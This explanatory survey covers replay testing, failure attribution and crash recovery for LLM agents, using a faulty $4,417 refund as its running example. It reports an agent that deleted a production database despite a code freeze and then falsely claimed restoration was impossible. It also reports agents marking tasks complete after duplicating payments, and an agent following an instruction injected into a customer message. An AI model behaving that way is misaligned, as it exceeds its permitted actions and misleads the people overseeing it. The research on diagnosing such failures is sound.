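Chawla and Koul built Chronicle to turn such recordings into tests. The developer marks boundaries in the code where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. Each time a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It removes secrets before storing anything.

Chronicle files these records by boundary name and crossing order. If the agent calls the model three times, Chronicle stores three numbered records under the name of the model-call boundary. During replay, the k-th crossing of a boundary receives the output from the k-th record. If new code calls the model a fourth time, or only twice, the counts don't match and Chronicle stops with an error.

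This check misses changes of order that leave the counts the same. Suppose a new version of the refund agent writes to the customer before it issues the payment. It still crosses each boundary as often as before, so Chronicle reports no problem, even though the customer would hear about the refund before the shop has made it. Chawla and Koul suggest also checking the overall order, but the version they tested doesn't do this. Counting also misses changes to a call's arguments. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use replay to study the causes of failures. They compare the position and content of each request with the record and end the replay at the first mismatch.

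Chronicle also depends on the developer to mark every boundary. An unmarked call that reads the clock or a database runs live without any warning. The software can't yet replay parallel tool calls. It also can't yet repeat an error that a tool raised in the original run, so it would be unsuitable for an incident that began with a timeout at the payment service.

### The refund in full replay and cut-point replay

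Suppose the developer sets the payment tool's new limit at $100. The two kinds of replay would treat the recorded run as follows.

| Call | Result in the record | Full replay | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the request | Refund request for order 4417 | From the record | From the record |
| Database looks up the order | Price of $38 | From the record | From the record |
| Model plans | Refund $4,417 | From the record | From the record |
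| Payment tool | Success | From the record: success | Live, with the new limit: refused |
| Model writes to the customer | Polite message about the refund | From the record | Live: a new message |

Full replay can't test the limit because the payment tool never runs. The harness requests $4,417 and receives the recorded "success" whether the new limit is $100, $1 million or missing.

The result would be different if the developer had put the limit in the harness, between the plan and the payment call, because full replay runs that code. But if the limit worked, the harness would never request the payment. Chronicle would find one fewer payment than in the record and stop with an error, so a successful fix would look like a broken test.

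In cut-point replay, the payment tool receives the recorded request for $4,417 and runs the new code. The developer adds an assertion (a condition that the test checks automatically) that the tool must refuse the request. The old code fails this test and the new code passes. The developer should connect the live payment tool to a test account, since the old code would otherwise send another $4,417.

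The harness can also either replay the last model call from the record or run it live. If it replayed the call, the agent would tell the customer about a refund that the tool had just rejected. Running it live avoids this but requires one model call, and the wording may vary, so the assertion should check the payment tool and not the message.

A limit of zero dollars would also pass this test, so the developer needs a second recording of a valid $38 refund that the tool must accept. A flat limit of $100 would pass both tests but still let the agent refund $42 on order number 42. Replay shows only what the new code does with recorded requests, so the developer still has to work out which other requests matter.

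### Chronicle's six incidents and 192 mutants

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and another model call. The incidents were the refund, a payment in the wrong currency, a share order that used a dollar amount as the number of shares, an email sent to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed the original tool and passed both the fixed tool and a version with harmless edits. A test that took every result from the record failed all three versions because it always replayed the recorded unsafe result.

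Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. A separate test with a small real model on a laptop found no measurable delay.

Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions, but so would running the agents again without a recording, because ordinary code with fixed outputs simulated the model calls in the six incidents. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, fixes and assertions together, so the six correct verdicts show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how many faults it would find in other people's agents.

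They then tested the assertions on 192 software-generated mutants of the fixed tools, each with one small change, such as a different constant or comparison. A test catches a mutant if its verdict differs from its verdict on the original fix. The cut-point tests caught 51 mutants, while the tests that took everything from the record caught none because they never ran the altered tools.

Of the 141 surviving mutants, 110 were impossible to catch with these recordings because the changed code either never ran on the recorded input or made the same decision as before. With a limit of $100, for example, changing "more than $100" to "$100 or more" makes no difference to a request for $4,417. Only a recording of a refund of exactly $100 would reveal the change. The other 31 mutants altered details that the assertions deliberately ignored, such as a status label, and still blocked the unsafe action.

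No surviving mutant let the recorded unsafe action through. The tests caught 62% of the 82 mutants that behaved differently on the recorded input. More recordings with different inputs would increase the number of mutants that a test could catch.

### When the agent makes a call that is not in the record

Cut-point replay becomes difficult when a live result changes what the agent does next. Suppose the payment tool refuses $4,417 and the live model responds by looking up the order again. The record contains only one lookup, which the replay has already used. The harness can then stop, return an error to the agent, or make the call for real.

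Chronicle's policy is to stop the replay, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software does so by default. That software stops if a call has no recorded result, a tool call doesn't match the record, or a recorded response goes unused. Stopping keeps invented results out of the test, but the developer doesn't find out whether the agent would have recovered and refunded $38. A replay that stops this way is inconclusive and shouldn't count as a failure of the new code. In this case, though, the payment tool had already refused the $4,417, so a test that checked the assertion at that point would still produce a result.

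The second option is to tell the agent that the lookup failed. The run can then continue without affecting outside systems. But the database did not fail, and the agent may apologise, ask a person for help or repeat the lookup until its budget runs out. The developer would then be testing how the agent handles a broken database, which can be useful if the record shows that the error was artificial. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a framework for reconstructing agents' decisions, allows such substitutes but records each one as a possible reason for a different outcome.

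A live lookup during a replay returns the order as it is now, with a $4,417 refund that did not exist when the agent first looked it up. A live payment would be worse, because it would move money again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software has a permissive mode that logs a mismatch and continues. Even in this mode, the operator has to give separate permission for live tool calls that read data, change data or have effects outside the system. The software treats every call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, as having unknown effects.

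DNative-Twin offers a safer form of live call, which runs on a read-only copy of the original data. A copy of the order database from before the payment would return $38 every time the agent queried it. This is the best option for finding out whether the agent recovers, but the shop needs to have kept such a copy, which an ordinary checkpoint doesn't include. For a test that runs after every code change, stopping is the better default because it prevents the test from passing based on a made-up or outdated result.

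A replay can also make live calls by accident. An earlier evaluation of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), replayed ten recorded scenarios. None made a live model call, but only two finished. That version took the model's responses from the record but sent the tool calls to the real environment. In one check, the replayed agent tried to connect to the remote machine from the original run. The October release can take many tool results from the record, but its developer has not yet repeated the evaluation.

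Missing records are especially likely when a developer replaces the model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the tool results from past investigations and comparing its conclusions with the old model's, step by step. This is a cut-point replay with the model live and the tools recorded. It takes few resources and uses real cases, but it works only while the new model looks up the same information. A better model might search for earlier refunds, which the old one never did, and the record would not contain the results.

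### Keeping a recorded incident as a regression test

A regression test checks that a new version of a program hasn't brought back an old fault. Chawla and Koul suggest that a team store the recording and its assertion with the agent's code and run the test after every change. If all the model's responses come from the recording, the test makes no model calls and runs in a few milliseconds.

Eventually someone will change the agent so that its calls no longer match the recording. The shop might split the order lookup into two database queries, for example, and Chronicle would then stop and flag the recording as out of date. Chawla and Koul suggest recording the incident again. But the agent may not repeat the mistake in a new run, and a recording in which it plans a $38 refund doesn't test the limit. The developer should keep the old model response with the $4,417 plan and replace only the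 database results. This makes the recording partly artificial, but does little harm to the test of the limit, because the payment tool has to refuse $4,417 whatever led the agent to ask for it.

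## Finding the step that caused a failure

A spending limit on the payment tool would have stopped the $4,417 refund, but the agent would still have planned it. To fix the agent as well, a developer has to find the step that caused the failure.

### Four questions about the cause

In the refund run, the harm occurred at the payment step, but the agent had already set the amount in its plan. The question "Which step caused this?" can mean at least four things.

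| Question | Answer for the refund run |
|---|---|
| Where did the harm occur? | Stage 4, the payment |
| Which stage first failed its criterion? | Stage 3, the plan, if a rule compares the amount with the order price |
| What is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run? | Stage 3, the plan |
| After which action was the right outcome out of reach? | Stage 4, if the agent cannot reverse a payment |

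The answer to the second question depends on the developer's rules. If the rules check only the format of each output, every stage passes and the question has no answer.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use the third meaning. They call a mistake decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, the same earlier steps, and later steps that adjusted correctly. The earliest decisive mistake is the cause. Taken literally, this definition nearly always selects the first mistake in the run, because everything before it was right and the definition makes everything after it right too. Suppose the refund agent had first misread the order number and then corrected itself during the lookup. The misreading would count as the cause, although it had nothing to do with the $4,417. People who apply the definition therefore still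 have to judge which mistakes mattered.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use the fourth meaning. They look for the agent's first database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. In the refund example, that change is the payment.

A fix may also work better at a step other than the one that caused the failure. A limit at stage 4 protects the shop from every faulty plan that exceeds it, whatever the cause, while a better planning prompt may prevent only this kind of mistake.

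### Asking a judge to read the trace

The easiest way to look for the cause is to give the trace to a judge. Zhang and colleagues test this with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together. The 126 short runs have at most ten steps each, and the 58 long ones have up to 130. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled these by discussion.

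The main judge was GPT-4o. Its best method for naming the agent, reading the whole trace at once, was right 53.5% of the time. Its best method for naming the step was to read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, and this was right only 14.2% of the time. That figure is a simple average of four results:

| Runs | Judge knows the task's correct answer | Judge does not know it | Random guess |
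|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25.5% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Long | 7.0% | 8.8% | 4.2% |

By this estimate, the judge did worse than random guessing on short runs when it was not given the correct answer. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) puts random guessing at 13.5% for the same runs, which would place the judge slightly above chance.

Newer models are much better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several in October on part of Who&When. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on short runs, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on long runs, from Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages match 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28, samples so small that the ranking of the models means little. For example, Claude Opus 5 appears to have been only one run behind on the long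 runs. In the same month, Naagarajan and Streif listed 52% and 28% as the best published results.

A developer who trusts such a judge will still look at the wrong step about half the time, but the verdict can narrow the search. On the long runs, GPT-4o picked a step within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time when it read the whole trace at once. Its errors also partly cancelled out over many runs. All three methods Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent most often responsible, which may be enough to decide which agent to improve first.

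### High scores without a diagnosis

A method can score well on these tests without examining what went wrong. In three sets of τ-bench runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures. In most of these runs the agent gave up, for example by transferring the customer to a person, and the label marks the step where it did so.

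They also used replay to check how many failures had a decisive step in their sense. For each failed run, they tested after every database change whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. The agent put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On those failures alone, the accuracy of the last-step rule fell to nearly that of a random guess. The share of failures with a decisive step varied widely, from none of 30 for one model on airline tasks to 87.4% of 199 for GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. A failed run may therefore have no decisive step for a developer to find.

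Who&When is less vulnerable to this shortcut. Always guessing the first step gives the correct answer for 16% of its short runs, and always guessing the last step does so for 12% of its long runs. Both rates are well below the best scores in October.

Other shortcuts come from the way researchers produce failures. *Who&When Pro*, a later dataset, contains runs in which researchers inserted an error at a known step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs from a text-based household game. In all but one, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the error 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, the trained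 models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the accuracy of judges without this training fell by at most nine.

Another dataset, AFTraj, contains both inserted errors and natural ones, which the agents made themselves. GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier that read each turn in isolation were each right on 82 of 163 failures. The classifier found more of the inserted errors (65.7% vs. 48.1%), but GPT-4.1 found more of the natural ones (54.5% vs. 20.0%). Developers mostly need to diagnose natural errors, so GPT-4.1 would be the better choice.

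These results also bear on a more optimistic claim by Zheng and colleagues, that a model can contain information about which step caused a failure without expressing it in its answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models as the models read the traces. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model itself found it in at most 14.3% when asked. The classifier may instead have learned what labelled steps tend to look like. Cha and colleagues reached 36.5% on short runs and 24.1% on long ones without any language model, by training on simple features such as a step's position and length.

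### Redrawing a step

A judge reads only the record of what happened in a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead describes software that changes one step of the run and observes what follows. In Shah's example, a support agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message and issues a refund. The agent decided to issue the refund one step before it called the refund tool, so a developer who blamed the call would be looking at the wrong step.

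The method treats the run as a causal model, in which each part depends on earlier parts. At step k, the agent has a state s_k, which contains its instructions, its tools and all the messages so far. It samples an action a_k from the probabilities its model assigns to possible actions given that state. A tool then returns a result o_k, which becomes part of the next state. At the end, a rule scores the outcome from 0 to 1. A developer can change one of these parts and rerun the agent from that point. The software offers five such interventions.

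| Intervention | Example for the refund |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same model | Ask the agent to plan again |
| Replace the action | Set the plan to $38 |
| Replace a tool's result | Return an order record that labels the price "amount paid" |
| Edit the history | Remove the order number from the customer's message |
| Change the model from this step on | Let a different model plan and finish the run |

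Redrawing is the basis for assigning blame. It changes nothing except the element of chance in one decision:

1. The software keeps all the steps before k as recorded.
2. It redraws the action at step k from the same model.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end, with new decisions at every later step.
4. It repeats this K times and counts the share of bad outcomes.
5. It compares that share with the recorded run and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

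Each repetition is a live continuation from the state before step k, so the result is a probability and not a single alternative history.

Suppose the refund agent mistakes the order number for the amount in 30% of its plans, and always pays whatever it has planned. The recorded run ended badly, so its share of bad outcomes is 100%. With many repetitions, the results would be:

| Stage redrawn | Bad outcomes | Change |
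|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request | 30% | −70 points |
| 2. Look up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| 3. Plan | 30% | −70 points |
| 4. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 5. Report to the customer | 100% | 0 |

The first two stages were sound, but continuing from either one has the same effect as continuing from the plan, because the agent also makes a new plan, which is right seven times out of ten. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show which step caused the failure.

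Shah's solution is the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After this step, another attempt no longer saves the run. In the table, the point of commitment is stage 3, the plan.

This rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which may come after the mistake. Suppose the agent notices the wrong amount in 5% of its redrawn payment calls. With 20 repetitions, we would expect one rescue, too few for the interval to exclude zero, so the rule would still select the plan. With 200 repetitions and ten rescues, the interval would exclude zero and the rule would select the payment. The developer would get a different answer from the same agent just by running more repetitions. It is better to compare the effects of all the steps and find where the large drop occurs.

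Redrawing also misses errors that the agent makes every time. If the prompt leads the agent to treat every order number as an amount, redrawing any stage gives the same bad refund, so it shows no effect at any step. The developer would then have to use another intervention, such as editing the history or replacing the lookup's result.

### When two steps share the blame

Some failures happen only when two steps go wrong. Suppose a second agent reviews each refund plan, and an incorrect refund goes out only if the plan is wrong and the reviewer approves it. Each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the software resamples it, independently of the other. In the recorded run, both went wrong.

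Let v(S) be the probability of failure if the steps in the set S keep their recorded mistakes and the software redraws the rest:

- v(neither) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- v(plan) = 0.3
- v(review) = 0.3
- v(both) = 1

If the software redraws the plan and everything after it, the probability of failure drops from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. If it redraws only the review, the probability drops to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would assign the failure to the reviewer alone, because the review was the last chance to stop the payment.

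The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a more sensible split. It adds the recorded mistakes one at a time, measures how much each raises the probability of failure, and averages over every possible order. With two steps there are two orders. If the plan's mistake comes first, it raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.3 to 1. Its share is

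½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = ½(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455.

The reviewer's share is the same, and the two shares add up to 0.91, the whole difference between the recorded run and a fresh attempt at both steps.

Shah's software came close to these values in a test with three steps, the third of which was irrelevant. It estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, with a total of 0.909. In another test, the redrawing method correctly identified the middle of three steps.

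Both tests used synthetic models with a cause that Shah had built in, so they show that the software calculates correctly but not that it can diagnose a real agent. The Shapley calculation in particular may not work on real agents, because to find v(review) the software redraws the plan but keeps the recorded approval. If the new plan is for $38, the recorded approval is still for $4,417. This contradiction can't arise in the synthetic model because its steps don't depend on each other.

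Other methods intervene differently. AgenTracer, as Shah describes it, replaces a recorded action with a known correct one and uses the results to train a model to identify the cause of a failure. This is closer to Who&When's definition of a decisive mistake, but it requires knowing the correct action. DoVer, which Cha and colleagues list among the methods that rerun a trace with interventions, tests a hypothesis about the failure. For example, a developer who suspects that the agent confused two numbers might relabel them and check whether the plan changes.

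### Whether a successful rerun means that the fix worked

Suppose the developer rewrites the planning prompt, runs the refund task again, and gets the correct refund of $38. With a 30% fault rate, the old prompt would also have given the correct refund seven times out of ten. Eight correct reruns in a row would happen 5.8% of the time without any improvement, so it takes nine to bring that chance below 5%.

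Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks with three frameworks for teams of agents, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and collected the 536 failed runs in a dataset called SymFail. Three annotators marked the earliest step where the trace showed an error that someone could act on. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of the failures, and at least two agreed in 95.9%. A fourth annotator then made the final decision.

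The replay software SymTrace restarts the harness with the original task and settings. It returns recorded results as long as the harness's requests match the record. At a chosen step, SymTrace can add a repair instruction to the model's input, and the model and tools run live from there on. Any difference in the outcome must come from that step or something after it.

Complete reruns reproduced the original failure 68.0% of the time, and replays up to the annotated step did so 80.8% of the time. The failure recurred in all three attempts in 41.4% of cases with complete reruns and 52.4% with replay. Every replayed step matched the record exactly, so the remaining variation came from the steps that ran live and from mistakes by the judge that compared the failures. In one case, Wikipedia's servers answered the original request but rejected the same request during the replay. The advantage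 of replay was also limited because 71% of the failures had only two or three recorded steps to reuse. Replay raised the reproduction rate by 9.8 percentage points for these failures, compared with 25.7 points for those with nine or more steps to reuse.

If every failure recurred with the same 68% probability, all three reruns would reproduce the failure in 31% of cases. The actual figure was 41%, which suggests that some failures recur almost every time and others only occasionally. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular failure. To test a fix, the developer needs to continue the run from the same step several times without the fix, and then the same number of times with it.

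Successful runs were unstable too. Luan and colleagues reran the tasks from 54 successful runs three times each, without changing anything. Of these 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A developer who had made a harmless change before one of the failed reruns could easily have blamed that change.

A rerun can produce a correct answer without fixing the original problem. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the web pages it retrieved did not contain the weather data. A complete rerun also lacked the data, but the agent used general knowledge to give an answer of 30%, which counted as correct on the benchmark.

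### How much of the repair comes from replay

Luan and colleagues then compared six ways to repair the 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts | Information given to the agents | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rerun | Up to 3 | Nothing new | 6.90% |
| Complete rerun with self-reflection | Up to 3 | The failed answer | 4.29% |
| Complete rerun with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | The failed answer and general advice | 3.73% |
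| Replay to the last step | 1 | A general instruction to check the step | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step | 1 | The same general instruction | 3.73% |
| Replay to a suspicious step | 1 | The type of problem and the evidence from the trace | 20.15% |

In the last method, software looks for symptoms such as repeated actions, unresolved errors or a claim that contradicts a tool's result. A judge can confirm or reject what the software finds. The first step with a high enough score becomes the target. Neither the software nor the judge receives the correct answer to the task.

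Agents that were asked to reflect or given a critic's advice did no better than agents that just tried again. Without the retry comparison, a developer might have credited the advice for repairs that would have happened by chance.

The suspicious-step method repaired 108 failures with one attempt each, while complete reruns repaired 37 with up to three attempts each. The study also tested replay to a random step, which gives the same control over the earlier part of the run but repaired only 20 failures. Most of the gain must therefore come from choosing a better step, telling the agents what went wrong, or both. This differs from the conclusion of Luan and colleagues that effective repair depends more on precise control of the run than on repeated attempts.

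Two more comparisons would help separate these. The first is a replay to the suspicious step with only the general instruction, which would show how much knowing the location helps. The second is a complete rerun with the evidence from the trace. No complete rerun in the study had this evidence, since the self-reflection and critic versions received only the failed answer. If complete reruns with it also repaired about 20% of failures, developers who just want a working result would need a good diagnosis but no replay. Developers who want to show that the instruction fixed the failure, rather than a lucky change earlier in the run, would still need replay.

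The study's counts of model calls per repair do not establish how much computation repairs require. For AG2, the study lists 400 calls for complete reruns, but the 157 failures that stayed unrepaired should alone have taken 471 attempts, so the count probably leaves out some calls.

### Choosing where to replay

Redrawing every step of a long run is expensive. For a run of 40 steps with 20 repetitions per step, the software has to make 800 continuations. If each runs to the original length, the agent takes

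20 × (40 + 39 + … + 1) = 16,400

steps to diagnose one failure. Shapley values cost more still, because the number of possible sets of steps doubles with each step, so Shah's software estimates them from a random sample of orders and stops when it reaches a budget.

Cha and colleagues try to predict which events are worth replaying before running any replays. They first measured the effect of removing each of the 163,815 events in a collection of traces. They then trained a model to rank the events in a trace using 13 features, such as how central an event is in the flow of messages and how uncertain the agent seemed. The prediction takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

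On kinds of trace not seen in training, the model's top five events included 93% of the five with the largest measured effects. A simpler weighted score found 73%, random choice found 45%, and picking the last five events found 29%. The 93% needs caution because it exceeds the 89% that the paper gives as the upper bound for five actual replays, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Most of the traces also came from adapted question-answering, mathematics and programming datasets rather than from working agents. On a small set of traces from a live agent, the simpler score's ranking had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects, which makes it useful but far from exact.

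A step can have a large effect on the outcome without being faulty. Removing the order lookup from the refund run could change the outcome completely, even though the lookup was sound. The ranking shows which steps most affected the outcome, but the developer still has to check them for mistakes.

Stage criteria can reduce the number of replays more simply. If the lookup passes a reliable check and the plan fails one, the developer can start with the plan and the payment. At 20 repetitions per stage, that takes 40 continuations instead of the 100 needed for all five stages.

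For a long run without such checks, the developer can use binary search, starting by continuing the run 20 times from a checkpoint in the middle. If any continuations succeed, the last chance to save the run came at that point or later. Otherwise, it came earlier. Six rounds are enough for 40 steps, so the search takes 120 continuations instead of the 800 needed to test every step. This assumes that the chance of success falls steadily as the run approaches failure. That may not hold if the agent gets into trouble, partly recovers and then fails for another reason, so the developer should also test a few steps on either side of the result.

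## Resuming from a checkpoint after the agent has acted on the world

Restoring a checkpoint does not undo side effects, which are changes outside the run's saved state, such as payments and sent messages. The checkpoint has no record of side effects that came after it, so the resumed agent may repeat them. A developer who resumes a failed run 20 times to find its cause can avoid making real payments by connecting the payment tool to a test account, but a harness that resumes a customer's refund after a crash has to use the real account.

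### A crash between the payment and the record

Suppose the agent has planned the correct refund of $38. The harness saves a checkpoint, sends the refund request to the payment service, and crashes before saving the result.

| Moment | Customer has received | Next stage in the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| After planning | $0 | Issue the refund |
| After the payment, before the crash | $38 | Issue the refund |
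| After the restart | $38 | Issue the refund |
| After the resumed payment stage, without a key | $76 | Report to the customer |
| After the resumed payment stage, with a key | $38 | Report to the customer |

Saving the record before sending the refund replaces one error with another. If the harness marks the refund as paid and crashes before sending the request, the resumed run skips the refund and the customer gets nothing.

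AWS calls a step idempotent if running it once or five times with the same input gives the same result, and advises developers to make every step idempotent before they add checkpoints. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying out $38 is not. An idempotency key, which is a label the harness sends with the request, can make the payment safe to repeat. The service carries out at most one request per key and returns the original result if the same key arrives again.

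For the refund, the harness would create a key such as `refund-4417-1` and save it in the checkpoint before sending the request. After the crash, it would resend the request with the same key. If the service had already paid the refund, it would return the result of the first payment without paying again. If the first request had never arrived, the service would pay the refund now.

The key must be the same after the crash as before it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action type, the request contents and a time interval. A harness that recalculated this key after a long interruption would get a different one, because the time interval would have changed. The contents may also change, because the resumed model might word the payment reference differently. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz,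 Şerban and colleagues, 2027) derives keys from a task identifier, which should avoid both problems.

Whether the key includes the amount also matters. Suppose the shop has already paid out $4,417, and a developer restores the checkpoint from the end of the lookup so that the agent can plan again. If the key includes the amount, the service treats the new request for $38 as a separate payment, and the customer ends up with $4,455. If the key is `refund-4417-1`, a service that follows the convention of the payment company Stripe rejects the new request because it reuses the key with a different amount. The shop then avoids paying twice, though it still has to recover $4,379.

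### When the harness cannot tell what happened

A harness can prevent a second payment without knowing whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) separated the two problems by injecting faults into software that ran agents' actions on a test database of alerts, tickets and cases. The full version kept a durable record of each action, sent idempotency keys, and checked the database after a crash. In 200 paired trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated effects in 117 trials.

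When Xu switched off only the check after a crash, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. The full version had about one-seventh of the throughput of the simplest one, although part of that slowdown came from authorisation checks and tamper-evident logs. The preprint used only 24 constructed cases.

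Checking first can also mislead, because an empty lookup after a timeout can mean that the action failed, is still running, or has finished but isn't visible yet (*RetryBench*, 2026). Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured the consequences in 25,930 episodes with nine models and simulated services. When an action's confirmation got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of cases. In the refund run, the agent would find no refund on the order and pay again, and then the first payment would go through as well.

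Li proves that checking alone cannot remove this risk unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit. If the first request is lost, the agent must eventually retry to complete the task. If the request is only delayed and has not arrived by then, the agent sees exactly the same evidence, so it retries in that case too. Waiting longer before checking helps but slows the task. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an agent that waited an hour before checking avoided duplicates and completed the task in 84% of episodes, at an average of 50 simulated minutes each.

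Offering keys for every action reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and the agents used them in 98% of episodes. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". It is therefore safer for the harness to create and store the key than to leave this to the model. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a criterion for the payment stage should check the payment service's records instead of the agent's report.

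### What a restore can undo

If an action has gone wrong, the harness may be able to take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one. For example, the shop could ask the payment service to recall the extra $38. Compensation doesn't return the world to its earlier state, because the customer may have seen the payment or spent the money. Li therefore counts compensated duplicates as duplicates, noting that "a refunded double charge was still charged".

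How much a developer can undo depends on the action. *Atomix* (2026) describes a travel booking in which the agent can release a flight hold at no cost and cancel a hotel for a fee, but cannot take back the confirmation email. *Cordon* (2026) holds such actions back until the work has passed its checks. After releasing them, it handles them through audit or compensation. A shop could hold back both the payment and the message until the gate accepts the plan. Holding back an action doesn't work if the agent needs its result to decide what to do next.

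*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Much of the damage an agent does can be recoverable when it happens inside a system that keeps copies. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. After deleting the database, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version. But a press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin's later post that "the rollback did work".

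In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson says that checkpoints reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" that it couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Either way, the agent's statement was wrong and delayed the recovery. Anyone unsure whether a restore is possible should check the list of saved copies rather than ask the agent.

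A refund is different because the money goes to an account that the shop doesn't control. An executive at Rubrik, a company that sells rollback software for agents, gave IT Brew the same warning about bank transfers. Restoring the shop's database from a copy made before the $4,417 payment would make matters worse by deleting the shop's record of the payment.

### When the software permits a restore that is no longer valid

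Keys and compensation deal with repeated or unwanted actions. A restore can also leave earlier and later work inconsistent, even if no action is repeated. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the second picks a time and sends the invitations. Someone then discovers that the first subtask used an outdated copy of a calendar.

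The software can restore the first subtask and run it again, so the restore is "controller-legal". But the rerun may produce a list that doesn't include the time in the invitations. The restore is semantically valid only if the work left in place still fits the new result.

DART is recovery software that tests for this before it restores anything. When a step fails, DART identifies the failed subtask and, if the agent has done that subtask several times, which occurrence failed. It then accepts a point in that subtask as a recoverable boundary only if the point meets four conditions.

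| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | The point belongs to exactly one occurrence of a subtask | The agent planned twice, and the label fits both plans |
| Closed | The subtask has reached a defined end point and its output is complete | The list of meeting times is half finished |
| Separable | Restarting there repeats only work in the failed subtask | The restart would also repeat the work of an earlier subtask |
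| Controllable | The rules on side effects allow a rollback past this point | The restart would go back past a sent email |

DART saves checkpoints at these boundaries and at the start of each subtask. Before it restores one, it makes two further checks. The first looks for committed consumers, later subtasks that have used the failed subtask's output and finished their work. If W(p) is everything that subtask p wrote and R(q) everything that subtask q read, then q depends on p if

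W(p) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅.

The proposed meeting times are in both sets, so DART does not restore the calendar subtask alone. The second check applies the rules on side effects to the particular checkpoint. DART restores the latest checkpoint that passes both checks, or reruns the whole task if none does.

### DART's experiments

Yang and colleagues tested DART with live models on navigation, scheduling forms and diagnosis. In 21 cases the failure came after the agent had committed some work, and they ran each case five times. The table shows the median number of actions repeated in successful runs.

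| Domain | Whole rerun | Restart of the failed subtask | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 | Failed | 1 |
| Scheduling form | 29 | Failed | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | Failed | 2 |

In one scheduling case, the agent had submitted the form but the final display failed. DART resumed after the submission and repeated only the last action.

Restarting the failed subtask is a weak comparison, though. A method that restored a fixed earlier point also succeeded in every navigation and diagnosis run, repeating four and five actions respectively. For ordinary failures, restarting the failed subtask worked as well as DART and repeated the same number of actions. With a GPT model, DART's success rate on one navigation test was only 80%.

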